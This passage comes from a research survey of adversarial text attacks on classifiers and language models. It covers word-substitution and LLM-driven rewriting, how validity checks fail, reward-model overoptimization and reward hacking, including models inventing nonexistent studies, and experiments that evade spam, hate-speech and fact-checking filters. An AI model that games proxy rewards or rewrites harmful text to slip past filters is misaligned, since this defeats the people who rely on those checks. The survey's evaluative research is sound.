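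Those rates are well above anything in the previous table, so a low validated rate is not inevitable. The rate depends heavily on the length of the review. LBA changed about 4% of the words in the long reviews, and 200 words of praise will still read as positive after so few changes. It changed 12% of the words in the short reviews, and nearly a third of those lost their label, although that figure includes any reviews whose sentiment was unclear before the attack. The volunteers did not rate naturalness. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rated altered reviews from a version of the attack that used fewer queries, and marked only 38% of the short ones and 68% of the long ones as "fully understood".

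GPT-4o also labelled the altered texts, and matched the original sentiment on 66.2% of the short reviews and 91.9% of the long ones. These figures are close to the volunteers', but the volunteers saw texts from the attack that used more queries, so the agreement is only suggestive. On unaltered short reviews, GPT-4o matched the official label 91.5% of the time. GPT-4o is acting as a text classifier here, so altered texts can fool it too. When Guo and colleagues attacked it directly, with at most 50 queries per text, they changed its answer on 72% of short reviews. Some of the mismatches may therefore be GPT-4o's mistakes rather than changes in sentiment.

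## Re-evaluations: how settings and automatic checks shape the success rate

An attack's nominal success rate depends as much on its validity constraints as on its search method. In 2020, researchers at the University of Virginia kept TextFooler's search method and tightened only its constraints. Its success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

### Thresholds from human judgements

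*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* first tested whether two attacks, TextFooler and the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, met their claimed standards. Ten crowdworkers rated, from 1 to 5, whether each altered text preserved the meaning of its original. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic search's. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, LanguageTool flagged "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

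The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which searches as TextFooler does but under stricter rules. They set these in three steps:

1. Workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the ratings, the researchers set the minimum cosine similarity between two words' embeddings at 0.9. TextFooler had used 0.5.
2. With that rule in place, they generated texts at five minimum similarities between sentence embeddings, from 0.95 to 0.99. Workers rated 100 texts at each level, and at 0.98 they agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived.
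3. LanguageTool rejected any change that added a grammatical error.

The last three columns show TFAdjusted's success rate with one of the rules removed.

| Data | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word rule | No sentence rule | No grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
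| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word rule matters most. The grammar rule hardly matters once the other two are in place.

The texts did improve. On short film reviews, the average rating for meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and workers asked to tell altered texts from real ones were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. One surviving success changes "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which flips the classifier's prediction but leaves the advice as negative as before.

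The missing 70 or 80 points were not all invalid attacks, because the strict rules also discard good texts. In a review that advises most readers to avoid the film, TextFooler changed "this could be a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The classifier switched from negative to positive, though most readers probably would not. TFAdjusted found no attack on this review. The rules also require the whole meaning to be preserved, which is more than is needed to keep the sentiment the same. The judges often disagreed too. On average, only about half of the ten workers chose the most common rating, so even with an average rating of 4, some readers could reject many of the texts.

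The same paper settles an older comparison between TextFooler and the genetic search. TextFooler's creators had reported a higher success rate for their method, but that lead came from looser constraints. Under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's looser rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed far more queries, about 3,200 per text against 77 under the looser rules.

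### Search spaces and query budgets

If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, an attack can produce (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with ten substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰, so no attack can try them all. *Searching for a Search Method* compared search algorithms within the same search space, which is defined by the substitutes and constraints. The table shows success rates against BERT on short film reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. WordNet is a database of synonyms, and HowNet groups words by their basic units of meaning.

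| Search algorithm | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic search | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

The same beam search succeeds on 22% of the reviews in one search space and 81% in another, while the three slower algorithms have nearly equal success rates within each space. So when a paper introduces a new algorithm and a new search space together, readers can't tell which of them helped. *Searching for a Search Method* makes this criticism of Zhang and colleagues, who claimed to beat Alzantot and colleagues' search but did not impose its constraints on meaning.

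Which search method does best also depends on the query budget. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes and no query limit, particle swarm had a success rate of 96.6% and used 62,346 queries per success, while word ranking had a rate of 91.9% and used 364. With a small budget, word ranking is ahead on both kinds of review, but the slower methods overtake it as the budget grows. At the smallest budgets, changing words in random order works better than ranking them, because ranking uses one query per word before the attack changes anything.

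This matters when comparing the searches with a trained generator that sends 48 candidates. The genetic and particle swarm searches keep a population of 60 texts, so 48 queries would not be enough to score the first population. Their success rates with unlimited queries are relevant only to an attacker who can make thousands of queries.

### Scoring fluency, similarity and misclassification together

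TextFooler uses its constraints only to discard bad substitutes. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2022), in *R&R*, put all the aims into one score. (This is not the Xu of the Yelp generator.) Their method, rewrite and rollback, blanks out three neighbouring words at a time and samples replacements from BERT, favouring those that bring the sentence closer to the original. It then computes

C = 5 min(1 − ppl(x′)/ppl(x), 0) + 20 min(s − 0.95, 0) + 2 min(m, 0).

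Here s is the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings, and m is the log probability of the likeliest wrong class minus that of the true class. Perplexity, ppl, measures how badly a language model predicts a text of l words:

ppl(x) = exp(−(1/l) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

Each term is zero when the text is good enough and negative otherwise, so the best possible score is 0. Doubling the perplexity lowers the score by 5 points, as does a similarity of 0.70 or classifier odds of about 12 to 1 in favor of the true class. Once the label has flipped, making the classifier more confident in the wrong label does not raise the score, unlike in Wong's reward for disguising spam.

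The program accepts every rewrite that raises C. It also has a 37% chance of accepting a rewrite that lowers C by 1, which lets it try changes that help only in combination. Every ten rewrites, it undoes any edit that isn't needed for the misclassification.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with TextFooler and CLARE, counting only texts with similarity above 0.95. Crowdworkers scored whether altered texts belonged to the original class (1 for yes, 0.5 for unsure, 0 for no).

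| Task (victim: BERT) | TextFooler | CLARE | R&R | Workers' average, R&R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 16.8% | 28.8% | 54.1% | 0.99 |
| Film sentiment | 26.0% | 48.4% | 63.4% | 0.85 |
| Question type | 1.8% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 0.89 |
| Hate speech | 30.6% | 31.0% | 55.3% | 0.76 |

R&R does best on every task, and it also leads at most other similarity thresholds. The question-type row uses Li and Roth's questions. On the same questions, also against BERT, Roth and colleagues reported 95.8% for their trained paraphraser and 88.5% for a low-compute word-replacement attack. They required a similarity of at least 0.8, measured with a different sentence encoder. The questions average eight words, so replacing one word can shift the embedding a lot. Most of the gap between 10.8% and 95.8% probably comes from the evaluation rules rather than the quality of the attacks.

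### Where each check fails

**Embedding similarity** captures a text's topic better than its exact meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) attacked the checks by replacing words with their opposites. "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", with a similarity of 0.93. The task was to decide whether the sentence followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the classifier correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. An automatic count with a threshold of 0.8 would record this correct answer as a successful attack. A fixed threshold is also looser for long texts, because changing one word affects the embedding less.

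**An entailment model** detects contradictions, but a rewrite can change a text's label without contradicting it. The most thorough search in Roth and colleagues' comparison changed "How can I get some free technical information on Electric Vehicle?" to begin "When can I get". The rewrite passed all five of their constraints, and the victim classifier correctly changed its answer from description to numeric value, since Li and Roth's scheme counts dates as numeric values. For a topic classifier, the entailment check would also wrongly reject "the movie is awful" as a rewrite of "the movie is great", even though the topic is the same.

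In the same experiments, a grammar model accepted "or can one find Rider College?" as a rewrite of "Where does one find Rider College?" Rule-based checkers can miss phrases that are grammatical but unnatural. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which breaks no rule of grammar but which hardly any reviewer would write. LanguageTool also struggles with the short movie reviews because the dataset is all in lower case.

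**Perplexity** limits favor predictable text, whether or not it keeps the original meaning. Morris also required that no replacement word be much less likely than the original according to GPT-2, and "Two women are standing down" passed. Perplexity limits can also reject unaltered text. Based on Xu and colleagues' figures, the typical perplexity of such text is about 29 for news and 194 for film reviews, so a limit of 100 would reject a typical film review.

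On hate speech, ranking the methods' texts by perplexity gave almost the reverse of the workers' fluency ranking. TextFooler's texts had the lowest log perplexity (3.53, against 3.99 for CLARE and 4.06 for R&R), but workers rated them the least fluent (3.61 out of 5, against 4.41 for CLARE and 3.94 for R&R). Part of the reason is that TextFooler succeeded on more predictable originals, whose log perplexity averaged 3.24, compared with 3.94 for those R&R succeeded on. Relative to those originals, TextFooler raised perplexity by about 34% and R&R by about 13%.

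### The selection effect

A check that is right 95% of the time can still accept mostly invalid attacks. Suppose that for every valid flip an attack produces k flips that change the true label, and that the check passes a share s of the valid ones and a share f of the others. The valid share of accepted successes is then

s / (s + kf).

With k = 30, s = 95% and f = 5%, this comes to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.5), or about 39%. Passing every valid text would raise it only to 40%. To reach 90%, the check could let through only 0.35% of the label-changing flips, about one in 280.

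A ratio of 30 is possible with an accurate classifier. In the simple two-class model from the theory section, it arises when the classifier errs on 1% of texts and the generator changes the true label in 23% of its rewrites. The 59% label preservation that Roth and colleagues' judges found would imply a k of about 13, if the combined checks were 95% right in both directions. (None of these calculations comes from the papers.)

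Morris provides some evidence against such high ratios. At any threshold, an ordinary synonym attack on the classifier succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack on the check. Morris concludes that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. But the two attacks were separate, so the comparison does not measure how many of the synonym attack's successes were invalid. The antonym attack also had to change at least three words, which is difficult in a short sentence.

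### Training against the checks

The check's 5% error rate applies to texts that weren't selected for passing it, but training does select for passing. Suppose a generator starts with k = 30 and learns to write only rewrites that flip the label and pass the check. Even if training keeps all such rewrites in their original proportions, 61% of the generator's output now has the wrong label. The check passes all of these wrongly labeled texts, so its error rate on them has risen from 5% to 100%.

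The proportions can also get worse, because some invalid texts earn more than valid ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model initially writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the third output has that feature, with a score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks sound. Light optimisation raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.82, but strong optimisation lowers it to 0.47, because the model now writes the third output 86% of the time. (The spurious scores and the averages are illustrative. Light and strong here mean a KL penalty with β at 0.1 and 0.02.)

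Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. A reward model predicts which of two texts people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of its choices. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

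Some of this happened without any training of the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n texts and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty). It peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Picking the top-scoring of 48 candidates gives a divergence of log 48 − 47/48, about 2.9 nats. An attacker who picks the candidate with the best validity score is therefore also optimising against the check.

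Larger proxies and more data improved the gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, and worked much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also show what happens if the proxy is simply the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of a proxy gain that is real is then

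Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half of the gain is real. This kind of noise can leave the gold score lower than expected, but it can't make the score fall. The decline must therefore have another cause, such as outputs that score well because of the proxy's systematic mistakes.

Later work suggests that a decline is common but not inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model learned to write more citations and legal jargon, and its reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a proxy's mistakes about the best outputs do the most damage. A proxy with these mistakes looks acceptable under light optimisation but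 fails badly under heavier optimisation.

By contrast, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that the gold score mostly stopped improving instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Their gold models still did not support between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward. The way models exploited a proxy depended on which proxy it was. Models trained against one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things in at least 97% of tests, while models trained against another avoided answering factual questions. Changing a text attack's entailment model might similarly replace one kind of invalid rewrite with another.

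More data for the proxy increases the true gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model this gain is at most proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or roughly the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons sets the limit, doubling the limit requires raising that number to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

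These experiments concern the quality of answers, not adversarial rewrites, so the size of the effect may differ for rewrites. Roth and colleagues had people check labels only after training, so we can't tell from their results whether stopping earlier would have produced more valid attacks. Wang and colleagues tested a possible remedy. For a random sample of outputs during training, they replaced the proxy's score with the gold score minus a penalty for exploiting the proxy. Checking 20% of outputs with small penalties worked better than checking 2% with large ones. A text attacker could be trained in the same way, with a stronger judge checking a random sample of its rewrites.

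### Why tuning is slow

If a study tests n texts and the true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Roth and colleagues' best result on financial news was 88% of 159 texts, which has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from about 83% to 93%. The human check covered 41 originals. If each counts as one observation, its 59% success rate has a standard error of 7.7 points and a 95% interval from about 44% to 74%.

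A test on 159 texts is too small to detect small improvements reliably. With beam search, the higher training temperature gave 88.1% and the lower one 82.4%. The difference of 5.7 points has a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference, a test would need about 1,800 texts per setting. Testing both settings on the same texts would reduce that number, but probably not to 159.

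Each comparison also takes a lot of computing time. Two training temperatures, four decoding methods and three seeds make 24 runs per dataset. At 4 to 64 hours per run, that is 4 to 64 days on one graphics processor. Changing the seed or decoding method also changes the results by more than the sampling error. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three will be about 8.5 points above the average, so a study that reports only its best run overstates what a single run usually achieves.

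About nine tenths of the sampling variance in the trained generator's validated success rate of 47% comes from the human check, which covered 41 originals. Collecting more human judgements would therefore reduce the variance much more than adding test texts would.

### A reporting protocol

These problems suggest five rules for reporting an attack:

1. **Compare attacks at equal validity.** A study should plot success over a range of thresholds, as Xu and colleagues did, or tune the attacks to a common level, as the Yelp study did with victim accuracy. Ideally, people should accept the same share of each attack's texts, because an equal threshold doesn't guarantee equal quality. With the similarity threshold at 0.95, workers still rated the similarity of CLARE's film reviews at 2.44 out of 5 and R&R's at 3.48.
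2. **Report success per candidate as well as per original.** Roth and colleagues' generator succeeded on 85.5% of film texts and 88.1% of financial texts, which look alike. But 41% of its individual film candidates succeeded, compared with 58% of the financial ones, if the published averages cover all originals.
3. **Fix the query budget.** Success at 10, 50, 500 and 5,000 queries per text would show which attack suits which attacker. Queries used in training belong in a separate figure.
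4. **Train with several seeds.** The average and the spread should appear next to the best run, including any runs that failed.
5. **Have people judge the final outputs.** The sample should come at random from the rewrites that an attacker would actually send, after all training and filtering, with unaltered texts mixed in to measure ordinary disagreement.

The human check can be inexpensive. Estimating a validity of 59% with a standard error of 3 points takes about 270 originals, or about 810 judgements if three people judge each one. At the 6 cents per judgement that the Virginia researchers paid in 2020, this would cost less than $50, though financial news may need judges who know the subject and charge more.

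## Experiments with people and prompted language models as attackers

A trained generator may rarely succeed because it writes badly, or because it is hard for anyone to rewrite a text so that it fools the classifier but keeps its true label. Experiments with human attackers help separate these explanations, since people understand the text and can revise it after seeing the classifier's prediction. A large language model can do the same without further training if its prompt contains the instructions and the feedback.

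### People who change single words

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a sentiment classifier. It was a fine-tuned RoBERTa that labelled 93.8% of long film reviews correctly. The workers did four tasks in order:

1. They wrote reviews with a given sentiment, and the classifier recognised it 90% of the time.
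2. They wrote reviews meant to fool the classifier, and 80% did.
3. They replaced words in existing reviews without any restrictions, and 86% of the results fooled it.
4. They replaced words in existing reviews while trying to preserve meaning and grammar, and 49% fooled it.

The workers had the most practice by the fourth task, so the constraints probably caused the fall from 86% to 49%. Researchers with experience in language processing also tried the fourth task and did worse than the crowdworkers.

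In that task, people could swap words but not add or delete any. They saw the classifier's confidence after each version, and colours marked the words that affected it most. Other people then rated the results, and the output of four token-modification attacks on the same 170 reviews, for sentiment and naturalness on five-point scales. The "both" column below is the product of the two columns before it and is not in the paper.

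| Attacker | Label flipped | Sentiment kept | Both | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The people's successful rewrites lost their sentiment far more often than the algorithms' did. Their failures kept it 90% of the time, so the classifier was largely responding to real changes of sentiment. Combining the figures, it changed its label on about 80% of the human rewrites whose sentiment had changed and on about 38% of those whose sentiment had not. (This calculation is not theirs, and it leaves out reviews that the raters found exactly neutral, as their percentages do.)

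TextFooler's 92% success rate shows that these reviews are not hard to attack. In one of them, it changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the meaning of the phrase. Readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was as hostile as the original phrase.

The differences in naturalness between people's rewrites and the algorithms' were small enough to be due to chance, but people made fewer grammatical mistakes than some of the algorithms. LanguageTool found more errors than in the original text in 35% of people's rewrites, compared with 57% of TextFooler's and 92% of BAE's.

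Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, an average of 10.9 for a successful rewrite that kept the review's sentiment. But this count excludes the queries used to colour the words, one per word, or about 200 for a 200-word review. With those included, people still used fewer queries than the genetic search, but may have used only slightly fewer than BAE.

### People with writing tools

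In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had contractors attack a classifier that screens stories for injuries. The classifier reads three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and rejects the fourth if someone gets hurt in it. The contractors had to edit texts containing an injury until the classifier accepted them, without removing the injury. They could change anything else, which makes the attack easier than paraphrasing.

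On the other hand, the researchers had made the classifier extremely cautious. It rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences too. In a test on 100,033 ordinary texts, it missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. Someone drawing injurious sentences at random would therefore need about 1,200 to find one mistake, whereas the contractors found one every 20 minutes.

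Writing tools cut the time per successful attack to 13 minutes. The tools highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, and when a contractor clicked on a word, they listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. After the researchers had retrained the classifier on several rounds of attacks, a successful attack took 44 minutes without the tools and 26 with them.

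Contractors could submit only texts that they believed described an injury. Other people then labelled the texts and confirmed an injury in 46% of the 1,492 training examples written without tools, 62% of the 4,904 written with tools, and 84% of the 1,584 examples in the final test. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial texts, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones, according to the appendix of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022).

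Ziegler and colleagues also had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, paraphrase the examples written without tools, and kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier let through. Only 21% of them described an injury. Some of the originals had not described one either, but even among those that had, more than half seem to have lost the injury when paraphrased. This is the selection effect again, since a paraphrase that leaves out the injury passes the classifier easily.

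Ziegler, writing as dmz, later reviewed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He writes that most of the contractors' examples were borderline because their instructions were to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury. Many contractors also found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The retrained classifier may have learned to recognise the style of these attacks without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

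A colleague of his then spent about 40 minutes with the tools looking for a flagrant failure. The resulting sentence began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury. The sentence clearly describes an injury, but it continues with a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying, so it is not natural text.

The same team failed to train a language model to do the contractors' job. They had no program that could determine the true label, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the text was harmless and one of the classifiers had wrongly flagged it. The model's output also became repetitive. The appendix gives a general reason why the task is difficult. If a language model could predict the true labels better than the best classifier, researchers could use it to build a better classifier,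 which would remove the attacker's advantage.

### A generator that imitates human attackers

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, point out that real attackers make much larger edits than most automatic attacks do, and learn from one another's successes. To try to imitate this, they trained T5, an encoder-decoder, on 16,900 human attacks from the first round of ANLI, in which people wrote entailment examples to fool a BERT classifier. T5 receives the first sentence or passage of an example and the correct answer, and learns to write what the human attacker wrote next. It gets no feedback from the victim classifier.

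In a second version, a small classifier steers the choice of each word towards the intended label. This generator mostly recombines phrases from the human attacks. For example, it combined a statement about the population of Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to make "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

Sinha and colleagues themselves rated 100 texts from each method. The success rates in the table count only texts with the correct label. The "both" column is again a product that the paper does not give. The last column is a BERT classifier's accuracy on the next round of human attacks, after training on the first round and the texts in that row.

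| Texts | Label correct | Fooled the original classifier | Both | Accuracy on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks | – | 78% | – | 32.5% |
| TextFooler | 51% | 96% | 49% | 27.9% |
| Imitation | 39% | 76% | 30% | 39.1% |
| Imitation with steering | 78% | 78% | 61% | 43.4% |

According to the theory section, a generator without feedback should fool a classifier about as often as human texts of the same style do. This holds almost exactly against the original classifier, where the imitations succeeded 76% and 78% of the time and the human attacks 78%. It does not hold against a classifier retrained on the first round, where the human attacks succeeded 56% of the time and the imitations 87% to 88%. The samples are small, but not small enough to explain a gap of over 30 points. Perhaps the recombined sentences are odd in ways that the human ones are not.

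Retraining on the imitations improved accuracy on later human attacks, even when the imitations were generated without steering and most of their labels were wrong. TextFooler's texts had more correct labels and a higher success rate, but retraining on them made the classifier worse. An attack's validated success rate is therefore a poor guide to its value for defence.

### Prompted models against spam and hate-speech filters

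*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, as both the attacker, which rewrites texts, and the victim, which classifies them. The victims received a description of the task but no training on it. The attack uses several copies of one model. One copy explains the victim's decision, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. The attack has access only to the victim's label and stops after at most eight rounds.

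Each experiment started with 100 texts that a filter should catch (300 for the second spam collection) and kept only those that the victim had classified correctly. The last column shows how many of GPT-4o's successful rewrites also fooled a separate classifier.

| Task | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Llama-3-70B | Fooled a separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% | 86% |
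| Spam, second collection | 47.4% | 61.3% | 99% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% | 68% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 100% | 72% |

An earlier attack from 2023, in which a language model makes fixed kinds of edits, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time against the same victim classifiers.

The attacking model's own similarity score was the only check on meaning, and no independent readers labelled the results. On hate speech, the published example suggests that many successes are not adversarial examples. The original tweet used a sexist insult for a woman and rated her 6 out of 10. The rewrite says "this person is a 6", which is still rude, but many annotators would no longer call it hateful or offensive. A toxic comment similarly lost all its swearing and most of its hostility. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge these "neutralizing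 effects".

Similarly, a rewrite of a false claim may no longer be false. A press release said that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. In the rewrite, he "supported" it, which is a weaker claim and might be true.

The spam results are more believable because a message's purpose is what makes it spam, and a politer wording can leave that purpose unchanged. In one example, a message telling the reader to call a number about an "important customer service announcement" became a courteous note about a change in billing, but it was still spam and gave the same number. However, the rewriting model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, which a real spammer would have to fill in.

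As with CAT-Gen, a rate in the last column may be high only because the true labels have changed. The 100% rate on hate speech fits that explanation, but spam rewrites carried over nearly as well.

### Prompted models against fact-checking systems

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked systems that search for evidence about a political claim and then judge whether it is true. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and another revised the instructions after each failure. The attacker had ten queries per claim and saw only the verdict, true or false.

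The experiment used 500 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. "Fixed instructions" means that the second copy of GPT-4o was absent.

| Victim | Accuracy on original claims | Success with fixed instructions | Success with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

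ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words in a database of fact-checked claims. When it found no match, it reported that it had too little information, which the study counted as an error. Almost any rewording produces this result, so the 97% figure is little evidence of how often the system misjudged claims.

The other three are fairly resistant. Perplexity was wrong on 14% of the original claims. At that rate, ten independent tries would succeed 77% of the time, but the actual rate was 20%. Its mistakes evidently depend much more on the claim than on the wording, as RoBERTa's did on entailment. Four token-modification attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against these three systems, but those attacks need confidence scores, so they had to be developed on a substitute classifier.

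Every rewrite had to pass two similarity thresholds, a check by GPT-4o that the central assertion was unchanged, and a coherence check by a smaller model. The thresholds were based on three annotators' ratings of 200 pairs of claims. Nobody rated the final rewrites, and Bethany and colleagues list such an evaluation as future work.

The successful rewrites used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues call these changes stylistic, but hedging can make a false claim true. To take an invented example, if a law bans nothing, "the law bans gas stoves" is false, but "the law reportedly bans gas stoves" is true once somebody has reported it. When GPT-4o first simplified each rewrite and removed ambiguous qualifiers, the attack's success rate against the three newer systems fell by 48% to 65%. This could mean that the complicated wording had caused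 the systems' errors, or that the simplification had restored the original claim.

### One query to the victim

An attacker limited to one query cannot revise its text after feedback. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first has the victim label 50 texts and trains a small substitute classifier on those labels. It then replaces words with synonyms until the substitute's prediction changes, and sends the result to the victim. GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025) are the victims, and no language model rewrites the text.

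With one query per text, the attack changed the victim's answer in 32.0% to 50.8% of cases, with the highest rate for GPT-4.1 on film reviews. With five candidates per text, the range was 56.1% to 80.7%. Neither count includes the 50 preparatory queries.

These rates come from tasks with finely divided labels. The film reviews had five grades, from very negative to very positive, and the other texts had six emotions. Wang and colleagues define success as any change in the victim's answer, so a move from "positive" to "very positive" counts. Readers often disagree about such distinctions, and a language model may answer differently when given the same text again. The paper reports an average embedding similarity of about 0.97, but this measure could easily miss a change of one grade, and the paper reports no human check.

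### The same stories rewritten by people and by a model

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct comparison of human and machine attackers. In it, 330 people and the language model Llama 3.3 received the same instructions to rewrite a personal story so that a classifier would take a true story for an invented one, or the reverse. They had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each. The classifier was a fine-tuned ModernBERT with 78% accuracy, and it had labelled all the original stories correctly with at least 80% confidence.

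| Attacker | Invented story labelled true | True story labelled invented |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten tries | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten tries | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3, first try | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Averaged over both directions, people succeeded 52% of the time and the model 54%, so an overall rate would have hidden the difference. For the last row, the researchers asked the model to paraphrase and did not mention deception. More than a third of the invented stories then passed as true after a single rewrite. Llama's ordinary prose has features that this classifier associates with truth, including longer and more complex sentences. The model wrote this way whichever label was the target, which helped it pass invented stories off as true but left it little chance of passing true stories off as invented.

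People changed their style according to the goal. To make a true story seem invented, they removed sensory detail and added words about thinking, in line with psychological theories of lying. Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, because it was more effective than the other two models they tried, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, so a newer model would not necessarily do better.

The asymmetry also casts some doubt on the results for content filters. Sultana and colleagues tested only attacks that make spam, hate or falsehood look acceptable, and a model with a habitually polite style has an advantage there. They did not ask the model to make a harmless comment look toxic while keeping it harmless.

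In this task, the true label is whether the events happened, so a rewrite cannot fail in the usual way, by changing the true label. It can still change the story. To check for this, the researchers had 349 other people judge whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. They then discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, 24% of the total, and none of the model's. If those 70 count as failures, people succeeded about 40% of the time. The check is lenient, because a rewrite can contain invented details and still fit the summary.

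In Mozes and colleagues' 2021 experiment on film reviews, human edits stayed valid less often than automatic ones when judged on sentiment, 58% against 82% to 93%. Pfründer and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that human edits stayed valid more often.

### Cost, fluency and validity beside trained generators

Human attackers cost the most per text. Pfründer and colleagues' participants took a median of 26 minutes per story, or about £3.90 at £9 an hour. Sultana and colleagues paid $0.07 per text for the full attack with GPT-4o and $0.015 for a simpler version in which one model rewrites without separate explanations. Bethany and colleagues paid $0.30 to $0.50 per claim.

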